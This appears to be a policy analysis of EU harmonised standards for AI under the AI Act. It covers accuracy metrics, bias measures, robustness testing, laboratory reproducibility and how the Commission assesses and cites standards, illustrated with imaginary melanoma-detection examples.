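If the reference box is 10 millimetres square and the software draws a box of the same size 3 millimetres too far to the left, the boxes share 70 square millimetres and together cover 130, so the IoU is 0.54. If the software's box is 4 millimetres too far to the left, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. The tester counts a match if the IoU reaches a cut-off, $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the software is counted as having found the melanoma in the first case but not in the second.

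The tester then counts the matches ($TP$), the melanomas without a match ($FN$) and the boxes without a match ($FP$):

$$\mathrm{DetA}_\alpha=\frac{TP}{TP+FN+FP}$$

Suppose the software draws 110 boxes. Only the cut-off differs between the rows of this table.

| Cut-off $\alpha$ | Matches | Missed melanomas | Unmatched boxes | Recall | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92 | 8 | 18 | 92% | 78.0% |
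| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 80% | 61.5% |
| 0.75 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50% | 31.3% |

If the pass mark is a recall of 90%, the software passes at a cut-off of 0.4 and fails at 0.5. As the cut-off rises, detection accuracy falls faster than recall because a badly placed box counts against the software twice, once as a missed melanoma and once as a false detection.

The draft calls the cut-off a "threshold" and describes 0.5 as typical, but the clause that defines the metric does not require that value. The unpublished clause on tasks may set a required value for some uses. For a related tracking metric, testers choose the matching threshold themselves but must report it, so an inspector could see what they chose.

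Changing the overlap measure has a similar effect. The draft also defines the Dice coefficient, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. The box that is 4 millimetres off scores 0.6 on this measure, so it becomes a match at the same cut-off of 0.5.

The right cut-off depends on what happens after the software draws the box. If a doctor then examines the patient, an error of 4 millimetres hardly matters, and an IoU cut-off of 0.5 is too strict. If a laser removes whatever is in the box, even 3 millimetres may be too much. Computing the IoU more carefully cannot settle this, so the draft is right that testers must take the consequences of errors into account. It could still have required them to justify the cut-off in writing before the test.

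The enquiry draft also contains mistakes. In one tracking metric, the definitions of missed objects and false detections are the wrong way round, and a sentence about the number of error types still has the placeholder "X" where the number should be. A more serious problem affects the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones. The usual definition is

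$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of features that a neural network extracts from each set of images. The formula in the draft appears to lack both the square and the factor of two. Two identical sets should score zero, as the same clause explains. With the factor of two missing, they would score $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$, which is 1 for a single feature with a variance of 1. Catching such errors is one purpose of an enquiry, and somebody may well have reported this one. But a laboratory that had tried the printed formula on two copies of the same pictures would have found it in minutes.

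### Language systems and general metrics

The draft standard on computer vision, prEN 18281, refers to ISO/IEC 4213, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, for recall, precision and other common metrics. The scope of ISO/IEC 4213 covers methods for measuring performance but not acceptable values. ISO and IEC registered the text as a draft international standard on 29 May 2026, and it will replace a 2022 technical specification. prEN 18281 lists the 2022 specification among its references, but its clause on recall and precision refers to the unpublished new edition. JTC 21 will have to remove this inconsistency, because testers need to know which edition contains the formula.

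ISO/IEC 23282 covers evaluation methods for language systems, as prEN 18281 does for image systems. ETUC's summary of its scope lists metrics, other evaluation methods, guidance on choosing among them, and requirements on the resources a test needs. Language is harder to evaluate than images because a translation or summary can be correct without sharing many words with the reference answer. A metric that counts shared words may then give a low score to a good answer and a high score to a fluent one that is missing a "not". The guidance on choosing a method could therefore affect the result more than any formula. DIN held its public enquiry on the draft from 4 September to 4 November 2026 and sells the text from €229.30.

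### Bias

The scope of prEN 18283 given on DIN's project page includes, in the context of the AI Act, bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". It covers bias in the data and bias from the design of the algorithm.

Depending on how the clauses read, this wording could give companies a lot of discretion. Suppose an employer specifies that its software should prefer applicants with unbroken careers. The software will give a lower rank to many women who took parental leave, and the provider could argue that it works as specified. The reference to the AI Act may block that argument, and discrimination law applies whatever a standard contains. Still, because a deliberate rule can be unfair, a standard on bias should require the provider to test the specification itself.

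The choice of measure matters just as much, because two common measures can lead to opposite verdicts on the same software. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are suited to it, and the software shortlists exactly those 80 people. "Equality of opportunity" compares the share of suited applicants shortlisted in each group, which is 100% for both. "Demographic parity" compares the share of all applicants shortlisted, which is 50% for men and 30% for women, a gap of 20 percentage points. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) describes techniques for measuring bias, but it was adopted as a technical report and so contains no requirements.

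To close that gap, the software would have to shortlist unsuited women, reject suited men or do some of both. Equality of opportunity has its own weakness as a measure, because it depends on knowing who is suited. If that judgement comes from managers who underrate women, the test will reproduce their prejudice. A committee that prescribed one of the two measures would be taking sides in a dispute about equality. If it allowed either, providers could choose the one their product passes.

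JTC 21 planned to submit the bias draft to the Commission by mid-June, before the enquiry. DIN's English-language draft edition is dated November 2026, so the enquiry has probably opened. Until the standard is ready, providers have mostly non-binding documents to work from. *Standardised bias?* points out that even the technical specification on treating unwanted bias, adopted from ISO, is not a standard.

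### Robustness and cybersecurity

A robust system keeps working when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that this description is too loose to test, because robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system has to withstand, and where it will operate. A tester must specify all three. For melanoma software, the requirement might be that recall falls by no more than two points when a patient uses an older phone in poor light. *Lost in Vagueness* also finds that the planned standards, which apply to all sectors, do not yet offer the range of technical options that the Commission's request calls for.

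The ISO/IEC 24029 series supplies methods for one part of this task. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), surveys existing ways to assess neural networks. Part 2, whose scope appears in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, covers formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that no disturbance within a defined range changes the system's answer. Such a proof gives a very strong guarantee, but only within that range, and is hard to obtain for large networks.

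Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* covers statistical methods, which test a sample of possible inputs. If a tester applies 1,000 random disturbances to a photograph and the network's answer never changes, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. This figure holds only for disturbances drawn the same way as those in the test. The scope of Part 3 does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

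Random sampling is also poor protection against an attacker, who looks for the one disturbance in a million that works. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers attacks separately. Its opening pages, published by iTeh Standards, list tests for poisoned training data, for inputs designed to mislead a model and for leaks of confidential information. They also include the heading "Attacker knowledge assumptions". These assumptions can decide the result of a test, because a system that withstands an outsider's attempts may fail quickly if the attacker has a copy of the model.

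According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. The clause on acceptance criteria is not public, but it shares a single page with two other testing clauses and the start of the next chapter, which leaves hardly any room for numerical limits on each type of attack. The introduction lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided the technical documentation justifies them. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after iTeh Standards' due date for that stage.

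This flexibility is reasonable for security, where a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date. But it requires an assessor to judge the provider's reasons, and a small authority may not have anyone able to do that.

### What technical validation involves

Technical validation checks whether a method measures the right property (validity) and whether it gives the same result in different laboratories (reproducibility). A method can have either quality without the other. For example, if doctors tend to put a ruler beside moles that worry them, software for detecting skin cancer may learn to recognise rulers. Every laboratory that tests it on such photographs would then report the same excellent score, which would overstate how well the software recognises cancer.

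Laboratories establish reproducibility through an interlaboratory comparison, like the round robin tests for vacuum cleaners. For an AI system, the organiser sends every laboratory the same software and written method, and decides whether to send the test data too. If all the laboratories use the same data, any differences in their results come from their software or from unclear instructions. Having each laboratory collect its own data according to the method is harder but more useful, because the comparison then also shows whether the rules for collecting data are precise enough.

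Suppose five laboratories each collect 100 melanomas and find recalls of 92%, 91%, 84%, 93% and 90% for the same software. The average is 90% and the standard deviation is about 3.5 points. Part of that spread is chance, since a system with a true recall of 90% varies by about 3 points between samples of 100. Statisticians separate the two components with the formula

$$s_R^2=s_r^2+s_L^2$$

where $s_R$ is the total spread between laboratories, $s_r$ is the spread from chance, and $s_L$ is the spread caused by the laboratories themselves. Here $s_R^2=12.5$ and $s_r^2=9$, which leaves 3.5 for $s_L^2$, or about 1.9 points for $s_L$. Five laboratories are too few for a precise estimate, but the example shows what an organiser can learn. Larger samples would reduce the 3 points. Only clearer instructions would reduce the 1.9.

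By a common rule, two laboratories' results for the same product should differ by less than 2.8 times $s_R$ in 95% of cases, which here is about 10 points. A provider could get 86% from one competent laboratory and 94% from another, so with a threshold of 90% the choice of laboratory might decide whether the product passes. A committee that sets a threshold without knowing this spread cannot tell how many sound products will fail or how many weak ones will pass.

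Validity requires other evidence. A tester could cover the rulers in the photographs and see whether the score drops, try the software in clinics that supplied none of the data, or follow patients for a year and count the cancers the software missed. The computer vision draft separates "intrinsic" evaluation, on labelled data, from "extrinsic" evaluation of a system's effect in use. Almost all of its metrics are intrinsic, so the provider needs further evidence that a good score helps patients.

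### Who has tested the tests

None of the published scopes, forewords or enquiry notices for these drafts mentions an interlaboratory comparison. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the committees' work is confidential and a trial might not have been announced. But CEN and CENELEC would have little reason to hide a successful trial, since it would be a good argument for a draft in trouble.

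JTC 21's experts check the drafts by reading and commenting on them. Many have years of practical experience with the metrics, and researchers have used recall and IoU so widely that the arithmetic is hardly in doubt. But nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, including its rules for data, groups and uncertainty, as a way to decide whether a product may be sold.

ISO and IEC work in much the same way, through expert drafting and ballots. Their other projects on the subject include ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. In early 2026 their members were voting on whether to begin ISO/IEC 26582, a standard for assessing an AI system's "functional correctness". These would add rules for testers, but the methods would still need to be tried in practice.

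Metrology institutes have the right skills, since they routinely organise comparisons between laboratories. France's LNE already evaluates AI systems. The EU also co-finances testing and experimentation facilities for AI in health care, manufacturing, agriculture and cities, where developers can try products in realistic conditions. Developers learn there how a product performs under a particular method, but little about whether the method is sound. But several of these facilities could run the same draft method on the same system, and the enquiry period would be a good time to do it. This would cost money and probably take some months, and the AI standards are already late. The Commission paid for round robin tests of vacuum cleaners, so there is a precedent for funding such work.

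*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a Joint Research Centre review of AI testing in general, covers about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks, the shared sets of test tasks on which developers compare their models. According to these studies, models may have seen the test questions during training, documentation is often inadequate, and testers may mistake random variation for progress. A benchmark named after a broad ability such as reasoning may measure something much narrower. Developers also have a commercial motive to tune their models to well-known tests.

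The review surveys published criticism, so it cannot show how common each fault is, and it covers benchmarks in general rather than JTC 21's drafts. In a later study, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Standards can correct this fairly easily by requiring a confidence interval, but it is harder for them to stop a public test set from leaking into training data, because a provider has to know the method in advance. One remedy is to publish the method and have an independent body keep the data secret, though somebody would have to run that body.

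Article 15(2) of the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, but there is little public sign that it has. Providers cannot test a product with the Joint Research Centre's review, though it is useful groundwork.

Companies' experience does not yet provide the missing evidence either. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations for their 2025 study, but none of the standards requested from JTC 21 had reached the enquiry stage when they published it. The organisations could therefore describe what they expected from the standards, but not the results of applying a finished test to a product.

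## How the Commission assesses a standard before it takes legal effect

A standard has legal effect only once the Commission cites it, so the Commission's assessment is the last chance to stop a poor test or a low pass mark. The Commission described this assessment on 12 February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions and had asked how the Commission supervises the AI standards.

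### What the Commission checks and what it leaves alone

The European Commission accepts in the reply that it is responsible for requesting standards, monitoring their drafting and assessing the finished standards. It has to make sure that the standards bodies followed the procedures in EU law and that a standard's content meets the legal requirements. If so, it considers that it has no power to interfere in the technical content, which is a matter for CEN and CENELEC.

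Whether a standard addresses everything in Article 15(1) is clearly a legal question, and whether testers should use a Wilson interval or bootstrapping is clearly a technical one. Setting a pass mark raises both kinds of question, because the number is part of the technical content but also determines whether the standard delivers the "appropriate" accuracy that the law requires.

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 divides the assessment into two steps. Under Article 10(5), the Commission and the standards bodies together check the standard against the Commission's request, so the organisations that wrote the text help to check it. Under Article 10(6), the Commission must publish the reference without delay if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. To withhold publication, the Commission therefore has to name a requirement that the standard fails to meet, and preferring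 another method is not enough.

### The officials who do the work

According to the European Commission, seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting "European Counsellors". Five are from the AI Office's "Regulation and Compliance" unit, and the other two, who are less active, are from units dealing with cybersecurity and with the coordination of standards. The counsellors' main job is to explain the AI Act to the experts and point out early where a draft departs from it.

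The Commission can hire outside specialists, known as HAS consultants, to assess harmonised standards. For AI standards, it decided to use staff from two units of its AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre. In the reply, the Commission says that when it relied on consultants, standards commonly arrived with faults that led to rejection or further revision. An official who sits in the working group can raise such faults months earlier, which is an advantage when the standards are already late.

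The arrangement also has a drawback, because the unit that advises the working groups is one of those that later judge the result. An official who has told the experts that a clause is acceptable will find it awkward to reject it later, whereas an outside consultant has less to defend. The Joint Research Centre could give a somewhat more independent assessment, although it too helped to monitor the drafting.

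### The checklist

For the final assessment, the officials will use a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC agreed on for the consultants. The Commission lists the checklist's main criteria in the reply, and the right-hand column of the table applies them to an imaginary accuracy standard for the melanoma software.

| Criterion | What it would mean for melanoma software |
|---|---|
| The requirements are coherent with EU legislation | The standard must not contradict Article 15 |
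| The standard does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably | It must not simply copy the word "appropriate", or explain what the legislators meant by it |
| The text leaves no room for arbitrary choices | Two testers who read it should carry out the same test |
| Tests are reproducible and appropriate, and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way | An authority should be able to check the result |
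| Requirements concern the product, not the company's competence or resources | The standard may require a certain recall, but not a certain number of statisticians |

These criteria suit tests of physical products better than they suit AI. Setting any accuracy threshold means interpreting the word "appropriate", because it turns the word into a number. Officials who applied the ban on interpretation strictly would therefore have to reject every threshold. If they also applied the ban on arbitrary choices strictly, they might reject every standard without a threshold, because the provider could then choose its own. The provider's choice is not arbitrary, however, if the standard specifies what evidence must be used to justify it. To accept a standard with a threshold, officials have to distinguish between applying a legal term and interpreting it, and there is no sharp boundary between the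 two.

The criterion on reproducible tests also provides less assurance than it seems to. An official can tell from reading a draft whether the instructions are complete, but not whether different laboratories would get the same result. The Commission does not mention a laboratory trial in its description of the review.

### The review of February 2025

The Commission first used the checklist on the AI standards in February 2025, two months before the original deadline. About a dozen officials from the AI Office, other digital policy staff and the Joint Research Centre reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. The Commission reports faults mainly in the level of detail in the technical requirements, the relationship between the standards, and their structure and scope.

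The Commission does not specify whether the requirements were too general or too detailed. They were probably too general, since the Joint Research Centre had warned a few months earlier against a large number of abstract requirements. An assessor cannot check compliance with a clause that requires the maker of melanoma software to "use suitable metrics".

Faults in how standards fit together can be harder to find, because each document may look complete on its own. For example, the computer vision draft relies on the dataset draft to cover the quality of test data. If the dataset draft left that to the standard for each type of system, neither would cover it. A reviewer would have to read all the drafts together to notice, which is a good reason to review them at the same time. JTC 21 later divided its trustworthiness standard into more parts, perhaps partly because of the comments on structure,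 but the Commission does not make that connection.

A dozen people are not many for this work, given how many comments the national bodies later made on the quality management standard alone. The Commission concluded from the exercise that it had the expertise it needed. The exercise showed that its staff can find faults of structure and detail, but a badly chosen error rate is harder to find in a text.

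### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The European Commission finds ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the quality management system that Article 17 requires because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and because their management systems have different objectives.

In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, losing a large customer is a risk under the ISO definition but not under the Act's. The unfair rejection of applicants is a risk under the Act even if the company loses no money by it. ISO/IEC 42001 does make organisations consider the effects of their systems on individuals and society, so the two approaches overlap in practice. But a company could have an excellent system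 for managing its own objectives without giving people the protection the Act requires.

This assessment required the Commission to examine much more than procedure. It compared the purpose and central concepts of a technical standard with those of the law, and they differed so much that companies needed a different standard.

### A threshold that is clear, reproducible and too low

Suppose JTC 21 adopts a standard for melanoma software that replaces a dermatologist's examination. Providers must test it on 500 melanomas from several hospitals, and the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for recall must reach 60%. The standard describes the data and the calculation so precisely that every laboratory gets nearly the same result. Software passes if it finds 322 of the 500 cancers. Dermatologists who examine the same patients find 425. (All these figures are imaginary.)

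This standard does well on clarity, reproducibility and objective verification. If the Commission treated the 60% threshold as technical content that it may not review, it would have to cite the standard. Authorities would then have to presume that software which misses 178 of 500 cancers has an appropriate level of accuracy, although the examination it replaces misses only 75.

The European Commission says its assessment also covers whether a standard offers "a guaranteed level of protection" on the essential requirements. Its promise not to interfere applies only if the standard meets that condition. This most plausibly means that the Commission cannot raise the threshold from 60% to 85% itself, but can refuse to cite the standard until JTC 21 raises it.

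A threshold of 80% is harder to judge. JTC 21 might argue that many patients wait months for a dermatologist, so software that performs slightly worse but is available at once will save more lives. A patients' organisation might reply that a false all-clear is more dangerous than a delay. To decide between them, the Commission would need evidence about waiting times, tumour growth and what patients do after a negative result. None of the criteria it describes sets an acceptable number of missed cancers. If it refused citation, it would also need reasons it could defend in court.

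So the Commission is likely to reject a clearly unreasonable threshold but accept a debatable one. In debatable cases, the committee's choice would take legal effect, even though the Commission formally made the final decision.

### What the Commission did with the radio standards

The clearest evidence of how strictly the Commission assesses standards is its treatment of EN 18031, three standards on the security of radio equipment such as internet-connected toys. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited them, but with restrictions.

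All three standards allow products whose users need not set or use a password. The Commission considered that this did not properly address the risk of unauthorised access. Such products therefore get no presumption of conformity with the security requirements concerned, but other products keep it.

The standard that covers toys and childcare equipment offered several ways of controlling access, some of which might not work with parental control. The Commission therefore made the presumption of conformity for this equipment conditional on control by a parent or guardian. The standard for devices that handle money listed digital signatures, secure communication, access control and "others" in its criteria for secure software updates. The Commission found that none of these methods was sufficient alone, so meeting those criteria gives no presumption of conformity with the legal requirement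 against fraud.

The Commission also excluded all sections headed "rationale" or "guidance", because they contain explanations and examples rather than specifications. If the AI drafts cover how to choose an accuracy threshold only in a guidance section, a provider may get no legal benefit from following that guidance.

The password clause closely resembles the 60% threshold. The option was clear, and any laboratory could check whether a product let its user do without a password. The Commission still rejected it because the protection was too weak. That was a judgement about the substance of a technical rule, so the assessment is hard to describe as a check on procedure and legal form alone.

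For a manufacturer that wants the presumption, the restriction has much the same effect as rewriting the clause. The standard still allows a product without a password, but that product doesn't get the presumption. In the melanoma case, the Commission could try something similar by withholding the presumption from software with a recall below 85%, but it would then have chosen the number itself. A court might object that the Commission should have done this through a common specification, which has its own procedure. The password restriction was easier to defend because the Commission only had to reject one option, rather than set a threshold.

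The citation decision appeared on 30 January 2025, and the legal requirements applied from 1 August that year, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*. Manufacturers that had designed a product around the password option had six months to change the product or find another way to show it was secure. A restriction late in the preparation of an AI standard could cause more trouble, because a provider might have to collect new test data.

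### Refusal, approval and later objections

The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard at all, sometimes for a formal reason. CEN prepared EN ISO 20387:2020, on the storage of biological samples, at the Commission's request. The Commission did not publish the standard's reference because it had no Annex Z, and CEN then revised the standard. The computer vision draft also had no Annex Z at its enquiry, so it could be refused for the same reason.

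When the Commission accepts a standard, its published reasoning can be very short. In a 2026 decision on six standards for digital product passports, it stated that it had assessed them together with the standards bodies and that they satisfied two articles of the relevant law, but the recitals do not explain why. People outside the process can therefore learn more about an option the Commission rejected, such as products without passwords, than about one it accepted. For an accuracy threshold, the reasons for acceptance would be at least as important as the reasons for rejection.

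A member state or the European Parliament can challenge a cited standard by making a formal objection under Article 11 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012. A member state might do this if it found that melanoma software which meets the standard misses most cancers on dark skin. After an objection, the European Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard. Until it decides, the standard still gives a presumption of conformity.

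An objection brings new evidence, but the Commission, which approved the standard, still makes the decision. Parliament can start the objection procedure but cannot veto the standard. An older law on the marketing of products, Decision No 768/2008/EC, took a similar approach. Its recitals (EUR-Lex) provide for the Commission to consult sectoral representatives and member states before deciding not to publish a defective standard. This consultation can give the Commission expertise it lacks, although for AI the sector's representatives may include the companies that wanted the disputed threshold.

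### What the citation of EN 18286 covers

The Commission cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, without restriction in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026, eleven weeks after CEN-CENELEC announced its publication.

EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have, among other things, a strategy for complying with the Act, testing procedures, data management systems and clear responsibilities. The checklist criterion that standards should not set requirements for a company's competence or resources cannot apply to EN 18286 in the usual way, because Article 17 itself regulates the company.

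Annex Z of EN 18286 cannot extend the presumption of conformity to the requirements for the AI system itself in Articles 9 to 15, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Other standards in what CEN-CENELEC calls a "broader suite" are meant to cover those requirements.

Suppose the provider of the melanoma software has a written testing procedure. A named manager approves the threshold in advance, an independent colleague checks the results, and the company keeps the records. This could satisfy a quality management standard even if the approved threshold were 60%. The procedure makes it easier for an inspector to find out who chose the threshold and why, but it doesn't make the threshold appropriate.

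Article 40 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17, which covers quality management, is in Section 3. On a strict reading, a quality management standard could not give that presumption. The European Commission evidently reads the Act more broadly, since it assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17. The broader reading fits the request for a quality management standard better, but a provider in a dispute might still have to persuade a court of it.

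### Whether private bodies may make these choices at all

All of this assumes that CEN and CENELEC may lawfully write such standards in the first place. Some legal scholars doubt it, at least where a standard involves a choice about fundamental rights. Their concerns can be put together as one argument:

1. A harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission cites it.
2. Some AI standards contain choices about fundamental rights.
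3. EU institutions may delegate only limited powers to private bodies, and must be able to review how those bodies use them against objective criteria.
4. The AI Act and the standardisation request do not supply such criteria for choices about fundamental rights.
5. CEN and CENELEC therefore may not lawfully make those choices.

The claim that cited standards are part of EU law comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited*. An Irish builder had used quarry material under the floor of a building erected in 2005. The building cracked, and the repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The builder sued the supplier, and the case came to involve EN 13242, a European standard for such materials. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether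 it could interpret the standard even though a private body had written it.

The Court held that it could interpret a cited standard, because such a standard determines whether a product benefits from a presumption in EU law and so forms part of that law. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, reads the judgment as an extension of the Court's jurisdiction. But the Court also held that the presumption did not bind a national judge deciding, under ordinary sales law, whether the material sold was fit for its purpose. By the same reasoning, a hospital might win a contract dispute over bad melanoma software even if the software met a cited standard.

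The judgment gives the argument only limited support. The European Commission points out that a draft without a citation has no such legal effect and is not part of EU law. The Court also interpreted a standard without deciding whether the EU had lawfully delegated the power to write it. Medzmariashvili discusses that delegation as a separate issue in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards*. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, thought the Court had signalled that it would also assess the legality of standards more actively.

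Some AI standards clearly involve fundamental rights. Writing a standard on bias, for example, may require choosing between treating suitable applicants equally and shortlisting men and women at equal rates. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making under the Act would take place in standardisation, by bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Veale told Euronews in 2024 that such standards were still being made "unaccountably and behind closed doors". This concern does not apply to everything JTC 21 writes, since the formula for the overlap of two boxes involves no choice about rights until someone uses it to decide which errors are acceptable.

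The limits on delegation go back to *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private-law bodies run a scheme to even out the cost of imported scrap metal, and an Italian steelmaker contested the scheme's charges. The Court held that an institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers, under the same legal conditions that bind the institution itself, but not wide discretion, because that would move responsibility for policy to a body that the Treaty had not entrusted with it.

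Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider of facial recognition software that does not apply them may need a notified body, and a small company may be unable to afford its own method. In *James Elliott*, the Court itself described a harmonised standard as a necessary measure for implementing the directive. One can still object that standardisation involves no delegation of this kind, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, nobody has to follow their standards, and only the Commission's citation creates the legal effect. That objection is serious, but it relies heavily on the standards being voluntary.

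Later case law makes the outcome harder to predict. In 2014 the Court allowed the EU's financial markets agency to restrict short selling, because the legislators had set precise limits and courts could review the agency's decisions. Supporters of standardisation can argue from this that some discretion is acceptable, though opponents can reply that the agency is a public body created by EU law, unlike CEN or CENELEC.

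Whether the legislators supplied objective criteria depends on the standard. For melanoma software, the Commission can compare a threshold with dermatologists' performance and the harm from missed cancers. People may disagree about the exact figure, but the product's purpose narrows the range. Older product laws also leave a good deal to standards, so rejecting every general requirement would invalidate much of EU product law along with the AI standards.

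Bias is more difficult, and the delegation argument is strongest there. No measurement can show which idea of equality a recruiter should follow. Discrimination law supplies some criteria that limit a committee's choice, for example by requiring a justification for rules that disadvantage one sex. But courts applying that law usually weigh the facts of a particular case, while a committee writing a standard has to decide in advance for thousands of products.

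The usual reply is that control by the Commission cures any defect. The Commission writes the request, follows the drafting, assesses the result and can later withdraw the reference. The Court relied on such control in *James Elliott*, where it referred to "detailed monitoring". In July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control and accountability, as van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin report. The European Commission lists the changes it made after the judgment, including new internal guidance on assessing standards and a move from the notices section of the Official Journal to the section for legislation. (It also lists its handbook on standardisation, although the version it cites dates from 2015.)

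This reply works only if the Commission's control covers the choice that causes the problem. If the Commission treated a measure of bias as technical content and did not examine it, a private committee would have decided a question about equality without effective review. The legal position would be much stronger if the Commission examined the measure and could refuse it, but the Commission could then no longer maintain that technical content is outside its powers. Its restriction on products without passwords suggests it does examine such choices when it sees a risk. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) likewise found that the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before approval.

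A court reviewing a citation decision would still need to know what the Commission had considered. If the decision stated only that a bias standard satisfied the Act, the judges could not tell from it whether anyone had compared different measures of equality. The Commission could greatly strengthen its case by publishing reasons for the choices it accepts as well as those it restricts. It is also unclear who would be liable for a bad choice. After a 2024 ruling on public access to standards, the law professor Kanevskaia told Euronews it remained to be seen whether the judgment would affect the liability of the Commission and the standards bodies for technical content.

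Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to settle hard ethical questions, and that merely recording existing consensus would leave those questions to developers or users. To leave less to the committees, they would prefer standards to require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with more legitimacy can decide locally. Gornet and Maxwell, in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), also see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice in AI governance.

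For melanoma software, such a standard could require the provider to publish recall and false alarms for each group of patients. A health authority could then decide whether 80% recall was enough for its clinics. JTC 21 would make fewer ethical choices, but authorities would need the staff and legal power to reject a product. The committee would still choose the groups and metrics, and a group missing from the report would be easy to overlook.

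## What applies when there is no harmonised standard

If the high-risk rules applied today, the provider of the melanoma software could follow a cited standard on quality management but none on accuracy. For accuracy, it would need one of the first three substitutes in the table, because the fourth, a code of practice, is for general-purpose AI models.

| Instrument | Who chooses the method and the number | Who can overrule the choice |
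|---|---|---|
| Common specification | The Commission | Member states' governments, before adoption |
| Guideline | The Commission | Authorities and courts, which need not follow it |
| Provider's own solution | The provider | A notified body, if the procedure includes one, or a national authority |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | The provider, within the code's rules | The Commission's AI Office |

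### Common specifications for AI

Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write technical requirements itself, as it did for HIV tests. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and the request must have failed in one of four ways:

- no European standards body accepted it;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
- the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns";
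- the standards do not comply with the request.

There must also be no cited standard covering the legal requirements in question, and no prospect of one within a "reasonable period".

The Commission can already show that CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline. It would find it harder to argue that no citation is expected within a reasonable period while JTC 21 is still advancing drafts. The Act does not define a reasonable period. The argument will become much easier to make if December 2027 approaches without an accuracy standard.

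The condition on fundamental rights matters most for bias. Suppose JTC 21 let providers choose between equality of opportunity and demographic parity, and the Commission concluded that this gave women too little protection. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard and prescribe one of the two measures in a common specification. Public bodies would then have made the choice about equality, which would remove much of the legal objection to letting a private committee make it. But if the Commission noticed the problem only after citing the standard, it would have to withdraw the reference first, because it cannot use Article 41 while the standard is cited.

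Before adopting a common specification, the Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies, researchers and civil society, with CEN and CENELEC as permanent members. A committee of member states then votes. Approval requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. These proportions resemble CEN's, but here ministries vote instead of standards bodies, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the Commission can often still adopt the specification, but not if it concerns the protection of human health or safety. A specification for melanoma software would therefore probably need a qualified majority in favour.

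Providers that don't follow a common specification must justify that their own solution is "at least equivalent", which can be hard to establish. Suppose a specification required melanoma software to find at least 85% of melanomas and flag no more than 10% of healthy people, and a product finds 93% but flags 14%. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them with melanoma, the product finds eight more cancers than the minimum and raises 396 more false alarms than the maximum, or about 50 for each extra cancer found. Article 41 doesn't specify how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, so the provider would have to defend its own weighting.

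A common specification is also temporary. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping part of the specification. A provider that designed its tests around the Commission's method might have to repeat them using JTC 21's method.

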